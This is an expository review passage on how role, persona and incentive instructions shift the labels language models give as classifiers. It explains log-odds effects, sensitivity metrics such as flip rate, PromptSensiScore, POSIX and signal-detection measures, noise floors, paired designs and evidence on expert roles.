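# How persona, role and incentive instructions change the labels language models give

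## What a role instruction is and how a model produces a label

A role instruction is text in a prompt that tells a language model who it is or whose viewpoint to take. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and the prompt is its input. People add role instructions when they use a model as a classifier, to give each item in a collection one label from a fixed set, such as toxic or not toxic, positive or negative, or correct or incorrect. The practice comes from human work, where a trained moderator labels posts differently from a passer-by, and someone on a bonus for accuracy may take more care. Only experiments can show whether a sentence in a prompt has any comparable effect.

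Suppose the item is the post "Only an idiot would vote for this bill", and the prompt is "Is this post toxic? Answer Yes or No." Here are four versions of that prompt.

| Version | Text added before the question |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | (nothing) |
| Expert role | "You are an expert in content moderation." |
| Personal viewpoint | "Answer as a supporter of the bill would." |
| Promised payment | "You will receive $100 for a correct answer." |

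The neutral prompt is the baseline. An expert role tells the model it has knowledge or skill, but does not define "toxic" or add any facts about the post, so any benefit has to come from a change in how the model uses what it already learned. The viewpoint version changes the question to what a particular kind of person would call toxic, and a supporter of the bill may well answer differently from an opponent. Some persona details, such as "Your name is Alex and your favourite colour is green", describe neither expertise nor a viewpoint and are irrelevant to the correct answer.

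The $100 is a promised reward, a category that also includes tips and threatened penalties. Nobody pays the model, and the promise doesn't change which answer is best. A stated scoring rule can change the best answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "unsure" scores zero. A respondent who is 60% confident expects to lose 0.6 points by answering (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3) and should abstain.

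"Role instruction" and "persona instruction" mean the same thing, though definitions in the literature conflict. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, cites "role prompt" and "persona prompt" as an example of this conflict and treats role and persona as one component.

### "You are" and "I am"

A prompt can also describe the person asking without giving the model a role, as in "I am a content moderator. Is this post toxic?" Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, call such a description an inquiry persona. They distinguish it from persona prompting, which addresses the model in the second person or describes a character in the third. In their tests, they put a profile of the asker before a factual question. For example, they ask which university the physician Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine at, with profiles of askers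 such as a medical historian, a high school student and an aspiring shipbroker. They argue that a model may reasonably adjust its phrasing to the asker but should name the same university each time.

The argument works because the shipbroker's ambitions carry no information about Aschoff. In classification, however, a description of the user is sometimes relevant to the label. For example, "I run a forum for ten-year-olds" indicates which standard of toxicity to apply, so a label that changes in response may be better.

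### System prompts and user prompts

Commercial models take their input in separate slots. The developer of an application writes a system prompt, which usually stays fixed, and the user prompt carries the item at hand. Google Cloud's *Use system instructions* defines system instructions as ones the model processes before it processes prompts, and names a role or persona as something to put there. In OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* the slot goes by the name of developer message and takes priority over user messages. OpenAI compares the pair to a function and its arguments in a programming language. (It also calls the slots "message roles", which has nothing to do with personas.)

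In a labelling job, a role in the system prompt applies to every post in the batch and has more authority than the same sentence would have beside the post. Experimenters put the role in different places, which can matter when comparing their results. Google's *Prompt design strategies* says that even the order of a prompt's parts can affect the response.

### From prompt to probabilities

Google describes text generation in two stages. First, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In Google's example, the probabilities after "The dog jumped over the" include 0.77 for "fence", 0.12 for "ledge" and 0.03 for "blanket". Then a decoding rule picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the rule always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings it draws at random and sometimes picks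 a less probable one.

The two tokens that matter for the toxicity question are "Yes" and "No". Suppose the neutral prompt gives "Yes" a probability of 0.441 and "No" 0.539, with the remaining 0.02 spread over other first tokens such as "It". Excluding those other tokens and rescaling gives "Yes" a probability of 45%. Developers can also rule out other answers in advance by restricting a classifier's output to a list of valid labels, as Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends.

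The natural scale for the effect of added text is log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

log odds = ln( P(Yes) / P(No) )

Log odds of zero mean that "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, while positive values favour "Yes" and negative values favour "No". A language model gives each token a raw score *z*, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. That sum cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so before any temperature adjustment the log odds equal *z*(Yes) − *z*(No).

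Now add a sentence to the prompt that raises the log odds of "Yes" by 0.4 for every post. With invented figures for three posts, and temperature at zero, this happens:

| Post | P(Yes), neutral prompt | Log odds | Log odds + 0.4 | P(Yes), added text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, the new bus timetable helped." | 2% | −3.89 | −3.49 | 3% | No, stays No |
| "Only an idiot would vote for this bill." | 45% | −0.20 | +0.20 | 55% | No, becomes Yes |
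| A string of slurs | 98% | +3.89 | +4.29 | 99% | Yes, stays Yes |

The sentence multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 1.5 for every post, but it changes only the borderline post's label. With a shift of this size, a label changes only if the probability of "Yes" starts between roughly 40% and 50%. The share of labels that change (the flip rate) therefore depends on how many items are in that band as well as on how strong the instruction is. In a data set full of clear cases, every probability could move without any label changing. Real instructions also don't shift every post by the same 0.4 in log-odds, and may push some posts up and others down.

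Many current models complicate this by generating a stretch of reasoning before the label. The probability of a label is then an average over all the reasoning *r* the model might produce:

P(label | prompt) = Σ P(*r* | prompt) × P(label | prompt, *r*), summed over *r*

A role instruction can change which considerations appear in the model's reasoning, or which label the model gives based on the same considerations.

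Reasoning also makes the probabilities harder to observe. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers cannot request token probabilities or set the temperature while reasoning is on, and they can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With Astra and Sol, the stronger models, a researcher has to run the same prompt many times and count the labels. If the true probability of a label for a post is 45%, an estimate from twenty runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is more than the whole shift in the table.

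### Pretraining and post-training

The scores result from two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text; Google Cloud likens the resulting model to "a sophisticated autocompletion tool". Moderators, partisans and schoolteachers all wrote parts of that text, so the model learns which words tend to follow from which kind of speaker. In post-training, the developer trains the model further with examples of good responses to instructions and rewards for responses that human raters or automatic checks prefer. The model then tends to treat "You are an expert" as an instruction to carry out, where a purely pretrained model might continue it as the first line of a story. Post-training also works against sensitivity to wording. Akpinar and colleagues describe instruction tuning, one form of post-training, as training on varied rephrasings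 of prompts so that a paraphrase matters less. Developers want a model to follow the instructions in a prompt and be unaffected by incidental wording, but it isn't obvious whether an expert role is an instruction or incidental wording.

### Known answers and contested labels

A record can settle which university Aschoff attended. For questions like that, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and a persona instruction can raise or lower that share without changing the correct answers.

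The question "Is this post toxic?" often has no such record to check the answer against. If ten careful annotators read the post about the bill, six might say "toxic" and four "not toxic", which makes the label contested. A data set will typically store the majority answer as correct, so a model that outputs "toxic" gets full marks on the item while disagreeing with four of the ten people. No single answer can match more than six of them. If the prompt asks for the viewpoint of a group to which the four belong, "not toxic" may be the accurate answer, but scoring against the majority would count it as an error. An accuracy figure for a contested label is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose judgement the model was compared with.

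Some questions in data sets that look factual have answers that depend on the asker. To filter these out, Akpinar and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers over five question sets and kept only the questions that both judged objective. This removed 0.7% of the sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 19.1% from PubMedQA, which asks biomedical research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe. The 19.1% is a rough figure because the classifiers make mistakes, but competent readers can plainly disagree about whether "maybe" is the right label.

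People ask models for both kinds of label. In research annotation, a model codes documents that human assistants would otherwise read. Schulhoff and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to decide which papers belonged in their survey. Measured against 100 human labels, 89% of the papers the model included belonged (precision), and it found 75% of those that belonged (recall). Two human annotators working separately on 300 articles had agreed on 92%, so the human labels were themselves slightly unreliable.

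Another use is content moderation. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* suggests using Gemini to filter what users send to an application and what the application sends back. Models also grade other models' answers. Akpinar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 mark SimpleQA responses against the known answers. They also had it judge whether responses showed a risk of stereotyping, which is much closer to a contested label. If a role instruction changes a grader's labels, it also changes the reported performance of the models the grader marks.

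### What developers now advise about roles

Developers' own guides are one reason role instructions are so common, though their claims for them have become more modest. In November 2025 Anthropic still called role prompting the most powerful way to use system prompts. It listed "Enhanced accuracy" first among its reasons and said a role could significantly boost performance in work such as legal analysis. The current guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, says only that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone" and that even one sentence makes a difference. Anthropic now uses the word "accuracy" for a different technique, putting a few well-chosen worked examples in the prompt.

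Google has moved in the same direction. In January 2026 Google Cloud listed "Assign a role" among its best practices for prompt design. By June it had removed that line, although it kept persona as an optional component and still says to define any role in the system instructions. In the Japanese edition of its developer guide, *プロンプト設計戦略*, Google advises putting role definitions for Gemini 3 in the system instruction or at the very start of the user prompt. The guide also reprints a system prompt that researchers found to improve results on agent benchmarks. The prompt opens by telling the model it is "a very strong reasoner and planner", but nine detailed rules follow, so the improvement is poor evidence that the role helps.

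OpenAI's advice varies from guide to guide. Its recommended developer message starts with an "Identity" section on the assistant's purpose, style and goals. Its sample prompt for labelling product reviews begins "You are a helpful assistant that labels short product reviews", which is phrased as a role but describes the task. The same guide has a sample prompt for building websites that gives the model an explicit expert role, "a world class web developer". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends one or two sentences on the model's function, context and job, and warns that personality instructions should not replace clear goals and success criteria. The later GPT-6 guide's prompting advice covers initiative, instruction following, writing style, delegation and testing, and does not recommend expert roles.

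None of these guides gives figures for how a role affects accuracy, so their softer wording hints at what the companies have seen but can't replace the experiments on expert roles. Google Cloud is blunter about pressure and flattery, telling developers to remove emotional appeals and "artificial pressure" from prompts. It says threats such as "very bad things will happen" sometimes helped first-generation models but no longer improve performance and often worsen it. It does not specifically mention promises of money.

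## What counts as sensitivity and how it is measured

Researchers can measure the effect of a role by the number of labels that change, the change in accuracy, or the shift in the probabilities behind the labels. A role that looks harmless on one measure can look disruptive on another. Researchers also have to decide which changes are faults. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of clinical models, focuses on unintended sensitivity, where the answer changes even though the meaning of the wording doesn't. Changes caused by an irrelevant attribute, such as a favourite colour, count as unintended, but changes caused by a viewpoint role don't. No metric can determine whether changes caused by an expert role are unintended, because metrics register wanted and unwanted changes alike.

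### Five measures on a small table

Suppose a model labels four posts under a neutral prompt, two rewordings of that prompt and an expert role.

| Post | Correct label | Neutral | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| B | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | harmless |
| C | harmless | toxic | toxic | toxic | harmless |
| D | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |

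The flip rate is the share of labels that change between two prompts. It is 50% (2 of 4) between the neutral prompt and the expert role, and zero between the neutral prompt and either rewording. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so it can also be used when labels are contested.

The spread between the best and worst prompt is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Here it is zero because every prompt gets three posts right. Adding the role corrects the label for C but makes the label for B wrong. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a much larger spread of 45.48 percentage points for Llama-2-70B-chat, an old open model whose worst prompt scored 9.38%. The spread depends on only two prompts, and it can grow but not shrink as a researcher tries more prompts.

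Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed the PromptSensiScore (PSS) because dataset averages hide this kind of cancellation. For each item *i* they take every pair of prompts and compare the scores *Y*, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong:

S(*i*) = Σ |Y(prompt *j*) − Y(prompt *k*)| ÷ number of pairs

PSS = average of S(*i*) over all items

Four prompts make six pairs. For posts B and C, the label given under the expert role differs from the label under each of the other three prompts, so S is 3/6 = 0.5. For A and D, S is zero. The PSS is therefore 0.25, well above the 0.1 below which Zhuo and colleagues call a model highly robust. PSS equals the average flip rate over all pairs of prompts when there are only two labels, but with more labels it does not count changes from one wrong label to another. Zhuo and colleagues used 12 prompts, three each of plain requests, role-play, emotional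 appeals and output requirements, so their published scores combine the effect of roles with the effects of the other prompt types.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, split the problem into sensitivity and consistency. They average the model's label probabilities for an item *x* over many rewordings of the prompt, which gives a distribution *p*(*y*|*x*) over the *C* possible labels. Sensitivity is the entropy of that distribution, scaled to run from 0 (always the same label) to 1 (every label equally often):

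Sensitivity(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) ln *p*(*y*|*x*) ÷ ln *C*

If the expert role counts as one more rewording, the model labels post B "toxic" 75% of the time and "harmless" 25% of the time, which gives a sensitivity of 0.81. Post C's sensitivity is also 0.81, and the average over the four posts is 0.41.

Consistency compares two items *x* and *x′* that belong to the same class:

Consistency(*x*, *x′*) = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*(*y*|*x*) − *p*(*y*|*x′*)|

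Posts A and B, both toxic, have distributions of 100/0 and 75/25 and a consistency of 0.75. Posts C and D, both harmless, score only 0.25, because the model usually calls C toxic and never D. (Errica and colleagues' class average includes each post paired with itself, which gives 0.875 for the toxic class and 0.625 for the harmless one.)

If sensitivity and consistency are both high, the rewordings cause similar mistakes across items of the same class, and a better prompt may help. If consistency is low, the problem may be the classifier. Errica and colleagues tested four models with 30 rewordings per task. When Llama 3 70B sorted scientific abstracts into seven fields, sensitivity was only 0.043, but consistency was 0.479 and accuracy 63%, so the model made much the same mistakes whatever the wording. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, sensitivity was 0.157 and accuracy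 57%. Adding one worked example per class lowered sensitivity to 0.048 and raised accuracy to 82%.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, work with the probabilities themselves. Their index starts from *N* prompts with the same intent, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the response *y* that the model gives to each:

ψ = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) × |ln( P(*y*ⱼ|*x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ) )|

Each term compares a response's probability under the prompt that produced it with its probability under another prompt. Dividing by the response's length in tokens, *L*, keeps long responses from scoring higher just because they are long. POSIX is the average of ψ over the data set.

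The earlier example of a sentence that adds 0.4 to the log odds of "Yes" includes the probabilities needed to compute POSIX, which the small table lacks. With two prompts and one-token responses, ψ is 0.20 for "Only an idiot would vote for this bill" and about 0.01 for each of the two clear-cut posts, so POSIX is 0.07. The clear-cut posts contribute even though their labels never change. Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index this way partly because accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Across eight small open models, they found that changing the template of a multiple-choice question produced scores of 0.81 to 1.67, while spelling errors mostly produced about 0.1. The drawback is that nobody outside OpenAI can compute POSIX for GPT-6 Astra, because the model doesn't return token probabilities.

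### Why accuracy can hide a change

Changes in individual answers also cancel out in large experiments. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave five open models 41 personas, such as a biologist or a religious person, and asked them multiple-choice questions under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy differed by just under one percentage point on average between two randomly chosen combinations. Yet of the questions a persona answered correctly under at least one combination, it answered 58% incorrectly under at least one other. Some of these errors are expected from the number of attempts, since a question with a 99% chance of a right answer each time has only a 62% chance of being answered correctly all 48 times. Even so, the model's answers clearly changed between combinations while its accuracy stayed nearly the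 same.

For a labelling job, the direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Take 500 toxic and 500 harmless posts, and invented results for a neutral prompt and a persona:

| | Neutral prompt | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts flagged | 400 | 450 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Total flags | 450 | 550 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Anyone who checked only accuracy would conclude that the persona did nothing, but a moderation team would find 22% more posts in its queue.

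An instruction could change how well a model tells toxic posts from harmless ones, or how much evidence it needs before it flags a post. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, measures the two separately. It assumes that each post gives the model some evidence of toxicity, and that the model flags the post if that evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence from harmless posts forms one bell curve, and the evidence from toxic posts forms another further to the right. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

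Under the neutral prompt, the model flags 10% of harmless posts and 80% of toxic posts. The threshold is therefore 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve and 0.84 below the centre of the toxic curve, so the curves are 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 standard deviations apart. Under the persona, the model flags 20% of harmless posts and 90% of toxic posts. The threshold is then 0.84 above the harmless centre and 1.28 below the toxic centre, so the distance is still 2.12. The persona lowered the threshold by 0.44 without moving the curves.

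The general formulas use the hit rate *H* (the share of toxic posts the model flags), the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of harmless posts it flags) and the function *z*, which turns a proportion into standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The criterion *c* is the label threshold measured from the midpoint between the curves, so a positive value means a bias against flagging. It is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = +0.22 for the neutral prompt and −½(1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22 for the persona.

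Accuracy stays the same here despite the shift only because half the posts are toxic and the two thresholds mirror each other. If only 500 of 10,000 posts were toxic, the same rates would lower accuracy from 89.5% to 80.5%, with *d′* and *c* unchanged. These totals also don't determine the flip rate. It is 10% if every changed label went from "harmless" to "toxic", but it could be as high as 30% if many labels changed in each direction, so a researcher has to compare labels post by post to measure it.

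In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same formulas to refusals, with unsafe requests in place of toxic posts and refusals in place of flags. They gave 13 models eight families of system prompt, with instructions such as "Refuse requests that may enable harm" and "Answer the user directly when possible". After adjusting for the model and the clarity of the prompt, prompt family explained 29% of the remaining variation in *c* and 8% in *d′*. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that favored refusing than under prompts that favored answering. However, these prompts set priorities instead of assigning personas, and the three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. The result is a good reason to look for a threshold shift when a persona changes labels, but it doesn't establish that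 personas work by shifting the threshold.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three models and 168,000 trials on factual questions. With equal widths, plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) as the threshold moves would give a line with a slope of 1, but Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, lowering the neutral prompt's threshold until it flagged 20% of harmless posts would raise the hit rate to about 87%, rather than the 90% expected with equal widths. The formula would then give a *d′* of 1.95, which looks like a loss of discriminability even though only the threshold has moved. Temperature shifted both discriminability and the threshold in Cacioli's experiment, so a comparison of personas should hold it fixed.

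Where token probabilities are available, researchers can avoid relying on a single threshold by ranking the posts by log odds and computing the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, converts the AUC to *d′* with the formula *d′* = √2 × *z*(AUC). It also checks the measure by reversing the answer options, or by stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts come from an AI. These changes should move the threshold but not change *d′*. To compute *c*, it adjusts the hit and false-alarm rates slightly, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%.

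### The noise floor

Models change some labels even when the prompt stays the same. The post about the bill has a 45% chance of "Yes" under the neutral prompt and 55% with the added sentence. At temperature 1, the model draws its label at random from those probabilities, so one run of each prompt will give different labels 50.5% of the time. Two runs of the neutral prompt will differ 49.5% of the time, so almost all of the flip rate is noise. In general, if the chance of "Yes" is *p* under one prompt and *q* under the other, the disagreement rate between the prompts exceeds the average disagreement rate within them by (*p* − *q*)².

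Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between repeated runs but doesn't eliminate it. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the model's majority verdict on the task. The average was 23.6% in about half the tasks and 2.9% in the rest. At temperature zero, the overall averages were 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the variation may come from the models favouring whichever answer is in a particular position. Yagubyan's "flip rate" compares each run with the majority, which gives lower figures than comparing one run with another. If 10% of the verdicts on a task are in the minority, two runs will disagree 18%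 of the time.

A noise floor is an estimate. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 outcomes, or 5.37%, changed between two runs, but the rate varied widely from model to model. Two runs are also too few to show whether the service was performing worse than usual during one of them. A noise floor measured on another model or in another week may therefore be wrong.

Rewording a prompt usually changes more labels than rerunning it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a model judge that gave each item an outcome label and a premise label at temperature zero. Identical reruns agreed on 93% to 97% of labels, with a kappa of at least 0.90 (kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68 for outcomes and 0.72 for premises. Replacing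 the label names with neutral codes, while keeping the definitions the same, lowered it to below 0.6. If an expert role had changed only as many labels as the rewording did, that would not have shown an effect specific to expertise.

A change of role can be hard to distinguish from a rewording. Yagubyan also tried two prompts on ten tasks, treating them as interchangeable wordings, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Both prompts gave the model a role. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other told the model to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and included step-by-step instructions.

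*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tests one demographic persona in two additional wordings and compares the resulting variation in score with the variation across four designs of simulated participant, a comparison that persona studies need. Rewording the persona moved the score by up to 13.3 percentage points, but changing the design moved it more in all four combinations of model and study.

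A persona also makes the prompt longer and pushes the question further down, so researchers need a control with filler text of equal length. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) describes a game in which the experimenters swapped the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" between the two options. Without a persona, the model never chose the option labelled "Cooperate" in 40 attempts. Adding any of the tested personas reversed its choice. The experiment included no meaningless prefix of the same length, so the reversal may have come from the added text rather than from the personas' content. Filler is sometimes harmless, but this has to be checked for each task. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), neutral paragraphs left the accuracy of two image-reading models close to 100%, while persuasive paragraphs of similar length caused large drops.

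### A paired design and a test

A single design can combine these controls. The researcher labels every post under the neutral prompt, several rewordings of it, the persona and a filler sentence. For the persona "You are an expert in content moderation", the filler might be "The message below appears in plain text". Everything else stays the same, including the model version, the temperature and the order of the answers. The researcher runs each condition several times and interleaves the conditions so that a temporary problem with the service affects them all. Comparing labels for the same post removes the effect of differences in difficulty between posts. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) uses this within-item pairing at temperature zero and defines the persona effect as the deviation from the baseline.

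McNemar's test is suitable for detecting a net shift in flags. Let *b* be the number of posts that go from unflagged to flagged under the persona, and *c* the number that go the other way (not the criterion *c* above). The statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and a value over 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the 1,000-post example, *b* − *c* is 100. The statistic is 100 if only 100 labels changed and 33 if 300 did, so chance is a poor explanation either way. Running the test separately on toxic and harmless posts shows whether hits, false alarms or both have changed. However, the test misses changes that cancel out. If 50 posts move each way, the statistic is zero although 100 labels have changed.

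A permutation test on repeated runs can detect changes in the distribution of responses when a prompt is altered. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample several responses to the original prompt and several to the altered one. They measure how similar the responses are within the original set and between the two sets, then compare the two distributions of similarity. They then pool the responses, split them at random into two new sets and recompute the difference, repeating this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits whose difference is at least as large as the observed one, with one added to the numerator and denominator. For labels, a researcher can shuffle the runs within each post and use (*p* − *q*)², summed over posts, as the difference, where *p* and *q* are the shares of runs that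 give the label under the original and altered prompts.

Rauba and colleagues tried their method on a healthcare question with instructions such as "Act as doctor". GPT-4's responses showed no detectable shift for any of four medical roles, but did shift for a comedian and for a reviewer at a machine-learning conference. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, shifted for three of the medical roles but not for the comedian. With eight roles and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34% if the tests are independent. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to 0.6%. GPT-4's comedian result, at *p* < 0.001, remains significant after that correction. None of Gemma-2-9B's medical-role results was reported at that level, so some of them may not.

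With enough runs, the labels from nearly any rewording will differ significantly from those of identical reruns. It is therefore more useful to compare whether the persona's flip rate, after subtracting noise, exceeds that of the rewordings and the filler. Resampling the posts with replacement gives confidence intervals for this difference and for changes in *d′* and the criterion.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of answer matching?

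All of these calculations assume that the researcher has read the model's answer correctly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from misread answers. Many studies look for an answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model respond. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong when a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently.

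Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers by these conventional methods and also used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 under the judge. (Their text also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with 12 templates and so small a deviation; 1.7 would fit.) The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. For mathematics problems, where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost equally stable rankings.

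This is strong evidence that bad scoring can make models look much more sensitive than they are. It is weaker evidence that models are stable on individual questions, because the headline figures average correctness across questions. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they gave only 52% of questions the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template. Across all six benchmarks the figure was 73%, so the template affected whether the answer was judged correct for roughly a quarter of questions. The study also did not vary personas or use contested labels.

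Someone labelling posts can avoid most of the problem of matching answers to labels by restricting the model's output to a fixed list. Without that restriction, a model given a persona might write "As a moderator, I'd remove this" instead of "Yes", and a crude parser would record a changed label or none. Errica and colleagues keep invalid answers as a separate category, so formatting failures aren't counted as changes of judgement.

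Work published in 2026 still reports sensitivity, though its quality varies. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark, for five models including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when words were replaced with synonyms, and to 94.2% when sentence structure was changed. In one example, the model changed its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary oedema after the case history was restructured, an error that could be dangerous. But the evidence is thin, since each condition had only 100 questions and the models are old. The main results table reports the rate of valid responses, adherence to instructions and textual similarity to a reference answer, but not accuracy. The conclusion gives accuracy as 98–99% for the original questions and 94–95%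 after restructuring. The objection that Hua and colleagues raise applies to the similarity scores, and Alkaeed concedes that these can miss a negation or the stage of a disease.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, avoid answer matching altogether by examining how combinations of words contribute to the log odds of the correct answer. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, whose meaning comes from the two words together. To find the joint contribution, they mask words and compute

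I(green, hand) = *v*(both words) − *v*(green only) − *v*(hand only) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the log odds. They do this for every combination of words in a question and keep the combinations with substantial effects. They then change only small details of the template, such as letter case or separators, and measure each effect again. Their Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) is the average of

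|I − I′| ÷ ½(|I| + |I′|)

where I and I′ are the effects before and after. An effect that doubles scores 0.67, and one that reverses its sign scores 2, the maximum.

Across 50 open models, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. In the cases Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of the substantial effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Models with higher IPS tended to change their answers more often. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in instruction-tuned models, and in prompts with worked examples. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. Chatterjee and colleagues, using POSIX, found that neither size nor instruction tuning reliably reduced sensitivity, so the conclusion about these two factors may depend on the metric.

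The high IPS scores are compatible with Hua and colleagues' findings, because a model can reach the same label through a different internal process, which doesn't matter to a user who needs only the label. The formula also magnifies small changes, since an effect that barely qualifies as substantial under one template and disappears under the other scores close to 2. Qin and colleagues found that varying the cut-off barely changed the ranking of models, but this doesn't make the absolute scores easier to interpret.

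Differences between models may explain more of the disagreement than the choice of metric. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compares decisions under four equivalent clinical wordings. Agreement was nearly perfect for Gemini 3 Pro (0.964) and GPT-5 (0.947), both since superseded, while weaker open models often changed their predictions. The wordings differed only in documentation style, so stable decisions across them do not imply that the same models would ignore a persona.

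## Expert roles and accuracy on questions with known answers

Telling a model "You are an expert in biology" should help it answer more biology questions correctly if biologists' writing contains more correct answers to them than other people's writing does, the role makes the model imitate what biologists write, and the imitation extends to the answer the model picks. The model must also be capable of better answers than it gives under a neutral prompt, because otherwise the role can't help.

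The premise about biologists' writing is plausible, but none of the experiments below tests it directly. It is less obvious that good biology follows the words "You are an expert", since textbooks don't open that way and people who announce their expertise online don't always have it. Even without a role, the form of an exam question may steer the model towards the kind of text that contains the answer. The other two premises are easier to test, by looking at how a role changes a model's writing and its score.

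### Early results

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported that giving a model a role improved its reasoning. They used 12 sets of questions, mostly arithmetic, common sense and symbol puzzles. Not all the roles were experts, and for puzzles about coin flips the model was told to act as the coin.

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of role. A model reads an instruction and a few worked examples, then describes the ideal person to carry out the instruction. One example pairs a request for five effects of deforestation with a description of an environmental scientist who studies ecosystems. Xu and colleagues also reported gains, but they used GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, many of which have no single right answer.

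Much of the early evidence was weak. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance in *Principled Personas*. Fifteen of the papers tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which, and some had no baseline without a persona.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared prompts with and without a role on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They tested 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and 50 were relationships such as friend or mother. The final version of the study covers nine open models, the largest being Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered it. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, no role made a significant difference.

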